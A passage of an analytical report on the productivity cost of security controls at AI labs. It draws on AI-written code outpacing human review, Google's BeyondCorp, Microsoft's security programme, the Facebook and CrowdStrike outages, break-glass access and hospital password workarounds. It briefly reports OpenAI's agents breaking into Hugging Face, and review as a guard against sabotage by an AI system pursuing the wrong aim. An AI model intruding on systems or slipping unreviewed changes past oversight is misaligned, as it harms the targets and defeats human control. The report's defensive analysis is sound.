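Theft of model weights is also too rare to study this way. The average firm in the FCA's sample made 35,000 changes a year, so at a 1.6% failure rate it would have about 560 incidents. It could try two approval processes on different teams and compare them usefully within months. Several years without a theft would not show a lab which of its controls had prevented one.

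To measure delay, DORA advises companies to record how long changes wait for outside approval, what proportion of low-, medium- and high-risk changes need a person's approval, and how confident staff are of getting a change through on time. A lab could take the same three measurements for requests to read model weights, although they would still not show how much of the waiting time was idle.

### When machines write most of the changes

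DORA's evidence on approval comes from a time when people wrote nearly all the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it merges into the shared code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year.

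Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. He et al. attribute only part of this rise to AI. Their main estimate of the gain, from comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, was 1.46 times.

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the company also began letting software approve some changes by itself.

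The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its original level, so the number without human review increased about ninefold. People still reviewed more pull requests than before, but most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month.

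He and colleagues found no sudden loss of quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after an AI-written change than a new feature. These measures would miss many slower problems, such as code that is hard to maintain, as well as sabotage, because nobody reverses a malicious change that appears to work.

The AI-written changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than comparable changes by the same author. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds at their company, although reviewers left about 9% more comments. Their comparison relied on the company's own labels for AI-written changes, and the labelled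 changes may have been harder in ways the researchers could not see.

The time needed for a person to review every change depends on how long a careful reading takes, which He and colleagues did not measure. The table combines their counts with an assumed reading time of 15 minutes and a 160-hour month. The last row increases the reading time in proportion to the size of the typical pull request, which grew from 35 to 61 lines.

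| Case, with one person reading every change | Changes per developer per month | Minutes per review | Review hours per developer | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 21.2 | 15 | 5.3 | 3.3% |
| April 2026, same reading time | 44.3 | 15 | 11.1 | 6.9% |
| April 2026, time grows with size | 44.3 | 26 | 19.2 | 12.0% |

On these assumptions, full human review takes up to 3.6 times as many hours as it did a year earlier. The estimate excludes authors' waiting time and the interruption to reviewers. It also combines the time spent on two safeguards that are otherwise easy to separate, because the same review guards against a dishonest engineer and against an AI system that has made a mistake or pursued the wrong aim.

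The company is unlikely to be typical, because it put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. Public code from AI developers is a closer comparison for a research lab. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and this rate held steady from early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. The review rate for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many coding agents at once, fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents can't explain the whole difference. Labs may also review their private code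 more strictly than the code they publish.

Review is weaker still across public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review. AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place, and the people involved were often instructing an agent instead of judging its code independently. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that, among changes people wrote with AI, contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster than core members did. If projects followed DORA's advice to give riskier changes extra scrutiny, one would expect the opposite.

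Separation of duties is weaker when an engineer can ask an AI agent for a change and then approve it herself. The log lists an author and a different approver, but only one person has taken part. To keep the control, a lab has to treat whoever instructed the agent as the author and require approval from somebody else. Applying this rule to every change would take 12% of each developer's time (last row of the table). Applying it only to the tenth of changes that touch weights, security code or monitoring would take about 1.2%, provided the lab can identify those changes reliably.

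## Google's zero-trust migration and engineers' productivity

Change approval takes time because a person has to agree. From 2011 onwards, Google tightened access for almost all its staff through a project called BeyondCorp, in which software decides each request. It was an early example of zero trust, a design that checks the user and the device on every request and gives nobody access just for being on the office network. Google's engineers described the project in a series of papers, which include a few figures on how much it disrupted their colleagues.

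### The trusted office network

Before BeyondCorp, an employee in a Google office could open internal services directly. From home or a hotel, she first had to start a VPN (virtual private network), software that makes a distant laptop behave as if it were plugged in at the office. Ward (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, objected that an intruder who gets past the firewall can reach the private network behind it fairly easily.

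Google also had a productivity reason for the change. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) reports that more and more staff were working outside the office, where the VPN slowed them down, especially on phones and tablets. Contractors needed only a few internal services, but the office network gave them access to many more. BeyondCorp therefore removed a daily nuisance while adding checks, and few of the controls at AI labs do both.

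### How Google checks a request

When an engineer opens an internal bug tracker from a hotel, her request goes to the access proxy, a server in front of Google's internal web applications. The proxy verifies her laptop by its certificate, a cryptographic file that identifies the machine, and her by her company login. It then queries a central engine that holds the access rules. If the rules allow the request, the proxy removes her login details and passes the request on over an encrypted connection.

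*BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) describes two layers of rules. Company-wide rules apply to every service; for example, a machine with a low trust level may not submit source code. Rules for a single service usually concern the person, for example allowing one group of vendors to use one application. The application can add more detailed rules about who may change what.

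The trust level comes from an inventory of every device. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) reports that the inventory drew on more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day, such as a new security patch or a failed scan. A program reads these records and sets the highest tier of services each device may reach. A laptop that has missed a minor patch may lose access to some business applications, while a stolen one loses all access.

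Devices in higher tiers can reach more sensitive data, so their credentials expire sooner and their users must confirm more often that they are present. Osborn and colleagues recommend giving each device the lowest tier that its work needs, partly because this interrupts the user least. By the same logic, people whose jobs require the most sensitive systems will be interrupted most.

A system like this denies access to legitimate users when its records are wrong. A technician may mistype a serial number, or swap a hard drive between two laptops so that one record describes both. Osborn and colleagues warn that a tiny fraction of mismatched records could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of applications they need. Google runs artificial records through the system to catch such faults early, and keeps a break-glass recovery route for a few maintainers. Records about people also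 needed work, and Google's *Preparing for a BeyondCorp world at your company* explains that the company first had to restructure its hierarchy of job roles.

### Simulating the rules before enforcing them

*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) explains that Google built a second network with the final rules already in place and moved computers onto it, rather than tightening the old network one service at a time. On the new network, computers could reach servers only through gateways such as the access proxy. Programs that tried to contact servers directly would fail, so the team had to find those programs before users did.

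The team first sampled all the traffic passing through the company's routers. This exposed programs that would break and some unauthorised traffic. Osborn and colleagues also found services that Google had supposedly shut down but were still running for no clear purpose.

The team then installed a simulator on employees' computers, which stayed on the old network. The simulator translated the new network's rules into rules for each computer's firewall, but at first it only logged the traffic that those rules would have blocked. The source address in each log entry identified the employee who would have lost a tool, and the destination address identified the service that needed repair. Software automatically moved computers with no such entries to the new network, and engineers started work on the services identified in the other computers' logs.

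The simulator could also actually block the traffic. Users could turn this mode on to check whether they could still work, and turning it off was much quicker than moving a computer back to its old network. Peck and colleagues say that without this mode they would not have had the confidence to migrate devices nearly as fast.

A simulation detects only what people do while it is running. If someone uses a program at random times, once every *τ* days on average, the chance that it appears in a log covering *T* days is

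*P = 1 − e^(−T/τ)*

| Average use | 30 days of logging | 45 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 99% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| Monthly | 63% | 78% | 95% |
| Quarterly | 28% | 39% | 63% |
| Yearly | 8% | 12% | 22% |

A month of logging therefore captures almost all weekly work but misses most quarterly tasks. Real habits are more regular than this formula assumes, and a program with many users is easier to detect, but rare tasks will still cause some of the surprises after enforcement.

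### Moving people and explaining refusals

Once Google had put its browser-based applications behind the proxy, the automatic process moved over 50% of its devices to the new network within a year. Earlier stages were slower, as Google took years to deploy the layer that checks a certificate before placing a computer on a network, and several more years passed before trust tiers fed into it.

After fixing the most common problems, Google went site by site and put every computer on the new network by default, with exceptions for people whose jobs relied on programs that still didn't work. It did this because new computers had been joining the old network, where people could keep adopting tools that broke the new rules.

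Each person selected for migration received an email with a timeline, the likely effects and places to get help. Anyone facing a business deadline could postpone the move on a website without asking for permission. Specially trained support technicians handled early problems and then taught their colleagues. Peck and colleagues granted temporary exceptions only to services with a concrete plan to comply. Osborn and colleagues wrote that software attached an owner and an expiry date to each exception, which put pressure on the service's developers rather than its users.

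The rules became complicated enough that people couldn't tell why a request had failed. *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that the proxy returned about 12 million refusals a day for web traffic alone, and that even an experienced engineer might need several minutes to trace one. Most of these refusals can't have stopped someone from working, since even 100,000 employees would each have met 120 a day. Programs that kept retrying probably caused most of them.

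Google built a website that replays a refused request and explains the refusal in plain language within seconds. If the user isn't in a required group, the page names the group and links to the form for joining it. These explanations would also help an intruder, so the site gives fewer details to less trusted users and devices, and sometimes tells them to contact support.

The company withdrew VPN access in a similarly gradual way. If someone had used the VPN for 45 days without reaching a service that needed it, software warned her that her access would expire in 30 days, and warned her again a week before the end. Anyone who used a service that needed the VPN during those 30 days kept the access. By the table above, though, a tool that someone uses once a quarter would more often than not go unused in the first 45 days.

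### Support requests as a measure of lost time

Google published few numbers about the effect on its staff, and none of them is in hours.

| What Google reported | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Devices moved by the automatic process | Over 50% within a year | The number of devices or people |
| Share of support issues that BeyondCorp caused | 0.8% at first, later 0.3% | The total number of issues, and the time each took |
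| Support issues against similar internal IT changes | 30% fewer | Which changes Google used for comparison |
| Refused web requests | About 12 million a day | How many interrupted a person |
| Time to put most of the basics in place | Several years | Staff time spent on the work |
| Temporary exceptions | No total | How many people held one, and for how long |

The fall from 0.8% to 0.3% is good evidence that the migration didn't overwhelm the support desk, especially since Google was moving more people at the time. It is weaker evidence about productivity, because it leaves out engineers who lose an afternoon finding a fix themselves or who give up on a tool. The share would also fall if support requests about other things rose.

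Peck and colleagues also gave a rough estimate, without publishing the calculation, that the time people saved by no longer needing the VPN easily outweighed the cost of the whole project. This is plausible because small savings add up in a large company. If 50,000 people each saved one minute a day, the total would equal the working time of about 104 full-time employees. But nobody outside Google can check whether the saving was one minute or ten seconds, and Google had reason to present the result well because it was selling access products built on the same ideas.

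People also had to do less under BeyondCorp than they do under a lab's controls on model weights. Most employees kept the applications they already used and reached them by a new route. Software decided immediately whether to allow each request, so nobody needed a colleague's approval every time they opened the bug tracker. Google's results show that a company can check every request with little visible loss of productivity, but they don't show that it can take away permissions or make people wait for approval with as little loss.

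### The tools that didn't fit

The hardest cases took years longer to migrate. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) describes what remained after Google had moved most of its work. Some outside software couldn't present a certificate to the proxy. Other programs needed direct connections to many servers, or admitted users only from a fixed list of network addresses. Several of these supported important functions such as finance and building security. Others had many users but no official support at Google, and had worked only because the old network allowed almost everything.

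Some of the engineers' own tools were hard to migrate. Engineers use SSH to run commands on remote machines and to move files. Cittadini and colleagues had found it easy to send SSH through the proxy and called the slowdown from wrapping the traffic negligible. But Gonçalves and colleagues report that some SSH work needed so much bandwidth that Google left direct connections open on the new network for everyone. It did the same for printers and an emergency chat service. A distant proxy also slows people down, and building more proxies for a small group of users may not be worthwhile.

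Google had too many employees to approve exceptions individually, so it let permanent staff grant themselves an exception by choosing a task from a list of known incompatible ones. Temporary staff had to go through a manager. This kept people working, but the number with exceptions grew. They fell into groups of dozens to thousands, and the BeyondCorp team understood each group's needs less and less. After the first successes, managers lost interest, money for the remaining cases ran short, and Google switched off the traffic analysis that had found incompatible programs.

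Gonçalves and colleagues recommend that exceptions at least expire and require renewal. Seven years earlier, Osborn and colleagues had described a rule that every exception have an owner and an expiry date, so either the rule was not applied to the self-granted ones or it lapsed. Peck and colleagues worried in 2017 that temporary exceptions would become common.

When offices closed during the COVID-19 pandemic, staff with exceptions could no longer reach the old network, which existed only inside the buildings. Many teams moved to the VPN during 2020 and 2021, and Google then withdrew their access to the old network and had them keep using the VPN in the office. This was a compromise because the VPN still granted access partly based on network address, but its rules were stricter than the old network's and each had a known owner. Google also built a narrower VPN that connects each user only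 to a set list of servers, and an SSH proxy that allowed it to close the direct connections.

For the final moves, Google again let people opt out for a limited time, but they had to describe the work that had broken and, if possible, name someone who supported it. The opt-outs gave the migration team the information it had lacked. Teams with competing priorities could ask the project's sponsor for more time.

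Gonçalves and colleagues gave no staffing, cost or duration for this work, but the dates provide a lower limit on how long it took. The earlier paper on the migration appeared in 2017, and some staff still needed the VPN in June 2023, 12 years after Google decided its old model was a problem. Gonçalves and colleagues wrote that the last 20% of the migration took disproportionate effort, without saying how much.

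### Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and made security its top priority in May 2024. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) puts the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) adds that this covered 11 months, or about 31,000 person-years. Microsoft had more than 100,000 engineers, product managers and designers, so the programme took up to a third of their time. Microsoft didn't say how much of this work went into access controls rather than fixing vulnerabilities, replacing keys and collecting logs.

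Several of the changes affected engineers directly. Microsoft cut the lifetime of personal access tokens, which let scripts log in on a user's behalf, to seven days. It turned off SSH for all its internal code repositories, removed permanent administrator rights over its engineering systems and began reviewing everyone's access every 180 days. It handed out over 15,000 locked-down devices in three months.

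If renewing one of the shorter-lived tokens takes 2 minutes, renewing it weekly takes about 1.7 hours a year. An engineer with five tokens would spend between 8 and 9 hours a year on renewals, or about 0.5% of her working time. A token that expires during an overnight job could waste more time than a year of renewals.

Microsoft's archived page *Protecting high-risk environments with secure admin workstations* describes an earlier generation of locked-down laptops, which ran only approved programs and confined email and other everyday software to a separate virtual machine. About 35,000 were in use, but only 30 to 40 connected to the company's most sensitive environments. Microsoft described the scheme as fairly expensive because it had to buy two machines for each person, and noted that users needed time to adjust to such a restricted device. It recommended negotiating over tools. For example,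 if a toolkit needed administrator rights to install, the IT department could install it in advance so that the user never needed those rights.

According to the archived page, there is no workaround for such a laptop. Microsoft was less confident about controls in general, and wrote in its 2024 report that developers and operators tend to work around requirements that conflict with their productivity. Both can be true, since an engineer without such a laptop can still ask a colleague who has one to run a command for her. Microsoft concluded that every security standard should also make developers faster and reduce their routine work. It gives teams ready-made templates so that the approved way to start a project is also the easiest.

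It did not publish figures showing that the standards met that goal. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports on protections instead. Phishing-resistant logins covered 99.97% of user and device pairs, Microsoft had withdrawn public access from more than 732,000 resources, and default settings prevented 83% of its build pipelines from downloading software packages from unapproved sources. According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three objectives had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress. None of these figures show whether engineers lost more or less time.

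A survey of Microsoft's developers comes closer to measuring the burden. For *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) invited 6,000 developers in India and the United States in June and July 2024, and 484 completed the survey. Respondents reported the hours they had spent on 16 activities in the past week, the share of time they would ideally give each one, and how productive they had felt. They wanted to spend less time on security and compliance. Kumar and colleagues tested whether developers who spent more time on an activity than they wanted felt less productive.

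The survey showed no statistically significant link between productivity and unwanted security and compliance work. Ten extra percentage points of this work went with a drop of 0.03 on what appears to be a five-point productivity scale, though the uncertainty in the estimate allows a drop of up to about 0.08. The link was clearer for unwanted time spent setting up development environments, where the same increase went with a drop of 0.16. This setup time could include some effects of access controls, such as rebuilding tools on a locked-down machine, but the survey had no question about the cause.

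The result is mild evidence that security work did not make developers feel much less productive, but the survey has serious weaknesses. Only 8% of those invited finished it, most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, and developers estimated their own hours. The survey took place during the company's security push, so the week it covered may not have been typical, and most of the restrictions had not yet been introduced. It had no separate category for time spent waiting for permission. Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to have allowed an outside group to measure how much working time its access rules take up.

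### What a machine learning lab can copy

A lab could simulate almost any new access rule before enforcing it. Anthropic's default block on outbound traffic would suit this, because the simulator's logs would list the connections that existing jobs need. The lab could also test tighter permissions by leaving a researcher's standing access to a storage system in place and logging each time she would have had to request it.

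A lab could also use those logs to estimate the lost time before it enforces the rules. Suppose the hypothetical lab simulates the rules behind its 450 lost hours a week and finds that ten badly configured tools cause 80% of the refusals. Fixing those tools before enforcement would cut the loss to 90 hours a week. The lab would still have to guess the idle share, but it would know how many requests there would be and who would make them.

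Simulation leaves the old access open to attackers for as long as it runs. Using it to decide what people need also means relying on their current habits, and Google found that staff had come to depend on access that nobody had meant to give them. A lab would have to spend staff time checking whether each refused request was necessary.

Explaining why access was denied is probably the easiest measure to copy. A researcher whose job fails with an unexplained error may spend half an hour looking for a bug in her own code. A message that names the missing permission and links to the request form would save most of that time, even if approval took as long as before. For storage that holds model weights, the lab could do as Google does and withhold these details from untrusted devices.

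Interactive debugging is harder to secure without slowing engineers down. When a training job stalls, an engineer may log in to one of its machines, attach a debugger to the running program and inspect its memory, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Google dealt with delay in its remote desktop software by checking the user once, at the start of the session, and then letting the traffic bypass the proxy. A lab could do the same for debugging sessions. But anyone who can run any command on a machine that holds model weights can read the weights, so checking the engineer's identity and laptop at the start leaves the main risk in place. To reduce that risk, the lab has to limit what she can do during the session, and those limits slow her down.

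A proxy's limited capacity slows large transfers. If it can carry 1 gigabyte a second, a 3-terabyte checkpoint takes 50 minutes to pass through. If 20 teams each send one at the same time, they all wait almost 17 hours. Connecting directly after a single check avoids this delay, as it does for Google's remote desktops. But the proxy then can't measure how much data leaves, so the lab has to enforce any egress limit elsewhere on the route.

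Research also changes faster than most office work. Google could assume that someone who used a payroll application last month would use it again, and most of its internal software already ran in a browser. But a researcher may write a program that contacts a service nobody at the lab has used before, which nobody could have predicted from earlier logs. Simulation can clear the backlog of old dependencies, but a lab still needs a fast way to approve new ones.

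## When access controls slow the response to an outage

Simulated rules and clear refusal messages help on ordinary days, when an engineer who lacks a permission can do other work while she waits for it. During an outage she needs access immediately, and the systems that grant it may also have failed. Access controls can then lengthen the time to restore service, one of DORA's measures of software delivery.

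### Facebook's outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline worldwide. Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's vice president of infrastructure, explained the cause in an engineering post the next day (Facebook, 2021). During routine maintenance of the backbone, the fibre-optic network that links the company's data centres, someone ran a command meant to measure the network's capacity. It cut every connection between the data centres instead. Facebook's tool for checking such commands should have blocked it, but a bug let it through.

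The loss of the backbone then caused a second failure. Facebook's smaller facilities ran its DNS servers, which translate web names into the numerical addresses of machines. Facebook had designed these servers to stop advertising their location to the rest of the internet whenever they couldn't reach a data centre, because that usually meant a faulty connection. With the backbone gone, they all stopped advertising at once, so the rest of the internet couldn't find them even though they still worked.

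Engineers could not log in to the data centres remotely because their usual connection was down, and so was the out-of-band network, a separate connection kept for such failures. Many of the tools they normally used to investigate outages relied on DNS and had stopped working too. According to Data Center Dynamics, employees also couldn't get into their offices or use the company's own security login.

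Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centres, including one in Santa Clara, California, as Bisnow reported. The company had made these buildings hard to enter, and the routers and other hardware inside hard to modify even with physical access. The engineers needed extra time to go through the secure access procedures before they could confirm the cause and reconnect the backbone.

They also had to restart services gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook had practised restarts in "storm" drills, in which it took a service, data centre or whole region offline. It had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone, but Janardhan credited the drills with a fairly quick return to normal.

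World Politics Review's *The Facebook Outage Also Highlights the Internet’s Aging Foundations* puts the outage at six hours, and the network monitoring company ThousandEyes puts it at more than seven. Facebook's account doesn't give a length. Access controls caused only part of the delay. Engineers would have had to travel to the data centres even if the doors had been open, because both remote connections were down, and they also spent time on diagnosis and the careful restart. Facebook did not say how much time each of these took, so the length of the outage is only an upper limit on the delay its protections caused.

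Janardhan acknowledged that hardening the systems against intruders had slowed the recovery, but concluded that "a tradeoff like this is worth it". The protection applies every day, while the delay matters only when remote access also fails. His reasoning is plausible, but he gave no figures for the time lost or the intrusions prevented, and he was responsible for the systems he was judging.

An out-of-band connection that survived the loss of the backbone would also have let engineers start work sooner, without weakening any access controls. Facebook didn't explain why its out-of-band connection failed. Outside experts who spoke to Communications of the ACM blamed the network's design more than the bug, and one of them, formerly of IBM's cloud division, was alarmed that a single audit tool could have been the only safeguard.

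### Encrypted disks and missing keys

During Facebook's October 2021 outage, engineers knew which buildings they had to enter, but security controls slowed their access to the equipment inside. In the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage, technicians around the world had physical access to the broken computers but could not always unlock the encrypted disks.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Most customers could restart their computers and receive a corrected file, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024). Others had to start each machine in a repair mode and delete the bad file by hand.

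Many companies encrypt their disks with BitLocker, a Windows feature that makes the data on a lost or stolen computer unreadable. During the CrowdStrike outage, technicians who started an encrypted machine in repair mode often had to enter its recovery key. American Banker's *Two key lessons from the CrowdStrike outage* reports that some didn't know where their organisation kept its keys, and that others found the keys were stored on a system that had also crashed. The research firm Forrester said that CrowdStrike caused the problem but BitLocker prolonged it.

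CrowdStrike and Microsoft both offered workarounds that did not need the BitLocker recovery key. On 20 July CrowdStrike published a procedure it called experimental for reaching the disk, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. Microsoft's alternative worked on some encrypted machines but required an account with administrator rights on each one, according to Tech Newsday's *CrowdStrike update*. A company that had removed those rights from its staff to follow least privilege had to find someone who still had them.

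These procedures sped up the repair, but if a technician can reach an encrypted disk without the key, a thief who has the computer may be able to as well. American Banker reported that, before the outage, people had published methods for extracting keys from a Windows device.

The public figures do not isolate the delay that encryption caused.

| What happened | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
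| Devices that crashed | 8.5 million | How many used BitLocker |
| Devices working again by the following Thursday | Over 97% | Why the rest still failed |
| Servers that Delta Air Lines reset by hand | 40,000 | How many needed a recovery key |
| Delta's loss over five days | $500 million | How much came from missing keys |

The 97% figure came from CrowdStrike, according to SecurityWeek's *97% of Devices Disrupted by CrowdStrike Restored*. Applied to Microsoft's estimate, it means that up to about 255,000 machines were still out of service after six days. The Delta figures come from the airline's chief executive, quoted in OPB's *Delta’s CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million* (2024). He attributed Delta's slow recovery to its heavy reliance on both CrowdStrike and Microsoft, not to encryption.

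Small delays per machine add up in a large outage. If finding and typing a key had taken five minutes for each of 40,000 servers, a team of 100 technicians would have spent about 33 extra hours each.

### What makes an emergency route work

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a book by Google engineers, advises companies to expect their permission system to break one day and refuse everyone, and to prepare the standard remedy, a break-glass route that bypasses it. In the book's chapter on least privilege, Barrett and colleagues recommend opening this route only to the team responsible for keeping services running, monitoring every use, and having the teams that depend on it test it regularly.

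They also suggest limiting the fallback to particular rooms with their own physical locks. Google had spent years removing the trust it placed in its office network, and the fallback again grants trust based on location, though with stronger physical security. Facebook's experience shows that such a room doesn't help if its locks or login depend on the network that has failed.

An emergency route can give an engineer far more access than the emergency requires. If it lets her open a session in which she can run any command, the log may record that she opened the session but not reliably show what she did in it. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many systems for recording such sessions. They prefer narrow tools that each do one thing, such as restarting a service, because a log of their use shows exactly what happened.

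Nobody can write a narrow tool for every fault, and the steps needed to undo a bad change may be impossible to predict. For these cases, Barrett and colleagues recommend sending every command through a proxy, a closely monitored machine. The company can require a colleague to approve each command, restrict the engineer to the machines involved in the fault, and disconnect the computer she is using from the internet. She can still improvise, but she works more slowly than she would alone.

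Multi-party authorization can also speed up a repair. A company that normally sends every change through code review may be unable to use its review system during an outage. If a colleague can approve an urgent command directly, the engineer doesn't have to wait for that system to recover, and no one gains the power to act alone.

An emergency access route is usable if it doesn't depend on the systems it is meant to restore, and if the person on call has recently practised using it. Recovery keys are no help if they are stored on machines that crashed in the same outage. Facebook's drills had covered the restart, but not the loss of remote access.

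The emergency route becomes a security hole when many people can use it, when their access outlasts the emergency, or when nobody reads the log. It also becomes one when the normal route is so slow that staff use the emergency route for ordinary work. The FCA's figures raised this possibility for software changes, and hospitals face the same risk when they let clinicians override limits on patient records. A log with few or no entries doesn't prove that the route is sound, because staff may never have needed it or may have found that it doesn't work.

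### When the tool refuses

Safeguards on AI models can hinder an investigation even when the investigators have full access to the evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, all of which they were allowed to read. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff first sent the material to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face named no provider, but CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* identifies Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic, among the models that blocked the work.

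The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The Chinese company Z.ai built it, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face said that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, but did not say how long the refusals had delayed its investigators. By running the model itself, Hugging Face also kept the attackers' data, including stolen credentials, inside the company.

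This restriction applied to a tool and not to staff, so it is a drawback of containing AI models. Giving the investigators more permissions would not have removed it. The remedy still resembles break-glass access, because Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an incident. It also said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Attackers can download open-weight models too, and CBS News quoted Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, as saying that users can bypass these models' safeguards.

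### A training run that fails at night

An outage at an AI lab can leave thousands of expensive chips idle. Suppose a lab's largest training run stops at two in the morning. The on-call engineer can usually replace a faulty machine and restart the job from the latest checkpoint without reading the weights herself.

This time the restarted job fails again, and she suspects that the checkpoint is damaged. Reading it requires a second person's approval, and everyone who could approve is asleep. The chips left idle during the wait cost

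*number of chips × price per chip-hour × hours of waiting*

The cluster sizes, the delays and the price of $2 per chip-hour in the table are all assumptions, and so is the cluster being idle while it waits.

| Chips | Cost per idle hour | 10-minute wait | 1-hour wait | 6-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2,000 | $330 | $2,000 | $12,000 |
| 10,000 | $20,000 | $3,300 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
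| 100,000 | $200,000 | $33,000 | $200,000 | $1.2 million |

If the lab can fill half the idle chips with smaller jobs, the loss halves. The six-hour delay to the model is small, at 0.4% of a 60-day run.

The engineer may be able to avoid the wait by restarting from an older checkpoint, which doesn't require her to read any weights. If the lab saves a checkpoint every hour, going back one repeats an hour of training. On 10,000 chips that costs $20,000, compared with $120,000 for a six-hour wait. Restarting this way won't work if the fault is in the code or the data, or if it damaged several checkpoints before anyone noticed.

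For those cases the lab could pay someone to be on call to approve requests outside office hours. At an assumed $50 an hour for the 128 hours a week outside a 40-hour week, this costs about $333,000 a year. On 10,000 chips, cutting one wait from six hours to ten minutes saves about $117,000, so three such failures a year would cover the cost. The break-even point is one failure every three and a half years with 100,000 chips, and about 29 a year with 1,000 chips. A lab with staff in distant time zones could instead ask someone who is already at work, who would also read the request more carefully than a colleague woken at 2 a.m.

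Letting the on-call engineer open the checkpoint alone would remove the wait and the standby pay. With four such failures a year on 10,000 chips, this would save the lab about $346,000 a year compared with keeping an approver on standby. But an attacker might then need only one stolen login to open the checkpoint. Assuming a theft of the weights would cost the lab $1 billion, solo access would cost more than it saves if it raised the yearly chance of theft by more than about 1 in 2,900.

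When a lab gives an engineer emergency access to a checkpoint during an outage, it can reduce the risk of a leak by leaving its egress limit in place. The engineer can still inspect the checkpoint without sending it anywhere.

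## Hospital staff who work around access controls

Hospitals supply some of the best evidence on how people get round access controls. The work is urgent, patient records are strictly confidential, computers log who opens them, and hospitals have let outside researchers follow and watch staff. No AI lab appears to have allowed this. A company can review every use of its emergency access route if engineers open it twice a year, but hospital staff often use a similar route into patient records for ordinary work.

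The urgency of care affects the access rules themselves. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to electronic patient records, notes that most safety-critical systems, such as railway signals and air traffic control, refuse access in cases of doubt, while health care grants it. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that care is often unpredictable and hard to map onto strict rules, so clinicians need to be able to bypass them when something unexpected happens.

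### What researchers saw on the wards

Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers. They also shadowed clinicians, interviewed 19 security experts, IT staff and executives, and collected reports from medical discussion lists. They argued that a researcher can't understand workarounds from the rules and access logs alone. For example, when someone borrows a password, the log records an ordinary login by the password's owner.

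Staff put sticky notes with passwords on medical devices and in the rooms where they prepared medication. Whole units shared one password for a device and taped it to the device. In some emergency departments, staff had written the supply room's lock code on its door so that colleagues who forgot it could still get supplies. Clinicians also lent each other passwords to read charts that both of them might already have had permission to open.

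Clinicians also worked around time-outs, which end a session when the user seems to have left. At one hospital, they put Styrofoam cups over the sensors that detected whether anyone was near the computer. At another, the most junior member of the medical team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. Koppel and colleagues cite an earlier researcher who saw clinicians leave their sessions open for the next person as a "professional courtesy", even during security training.

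The staff accepted that hospitals need security controls, but they put patients first, and the controls were often designed for a simpler working day than theirs. Doctors in training move to a different service every 30 days, so a hospital that limits their access to their current service has to change their permissions just as often. Colleagues may still consult a doctor about a former patient after she has moved and can no longer open the record. A physician who visits a hospital once a month may find that her password has expired, and spend as long at the help desk as with her patients.

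One hospital's record system refused to log nurses in if they were already logged in elsewhere, and it did not usefully identify the other computer. A nurse who had already put on a sterile gown for surgery had to take it off, or shout for a colleague outside to interrupt her work and end the other session.

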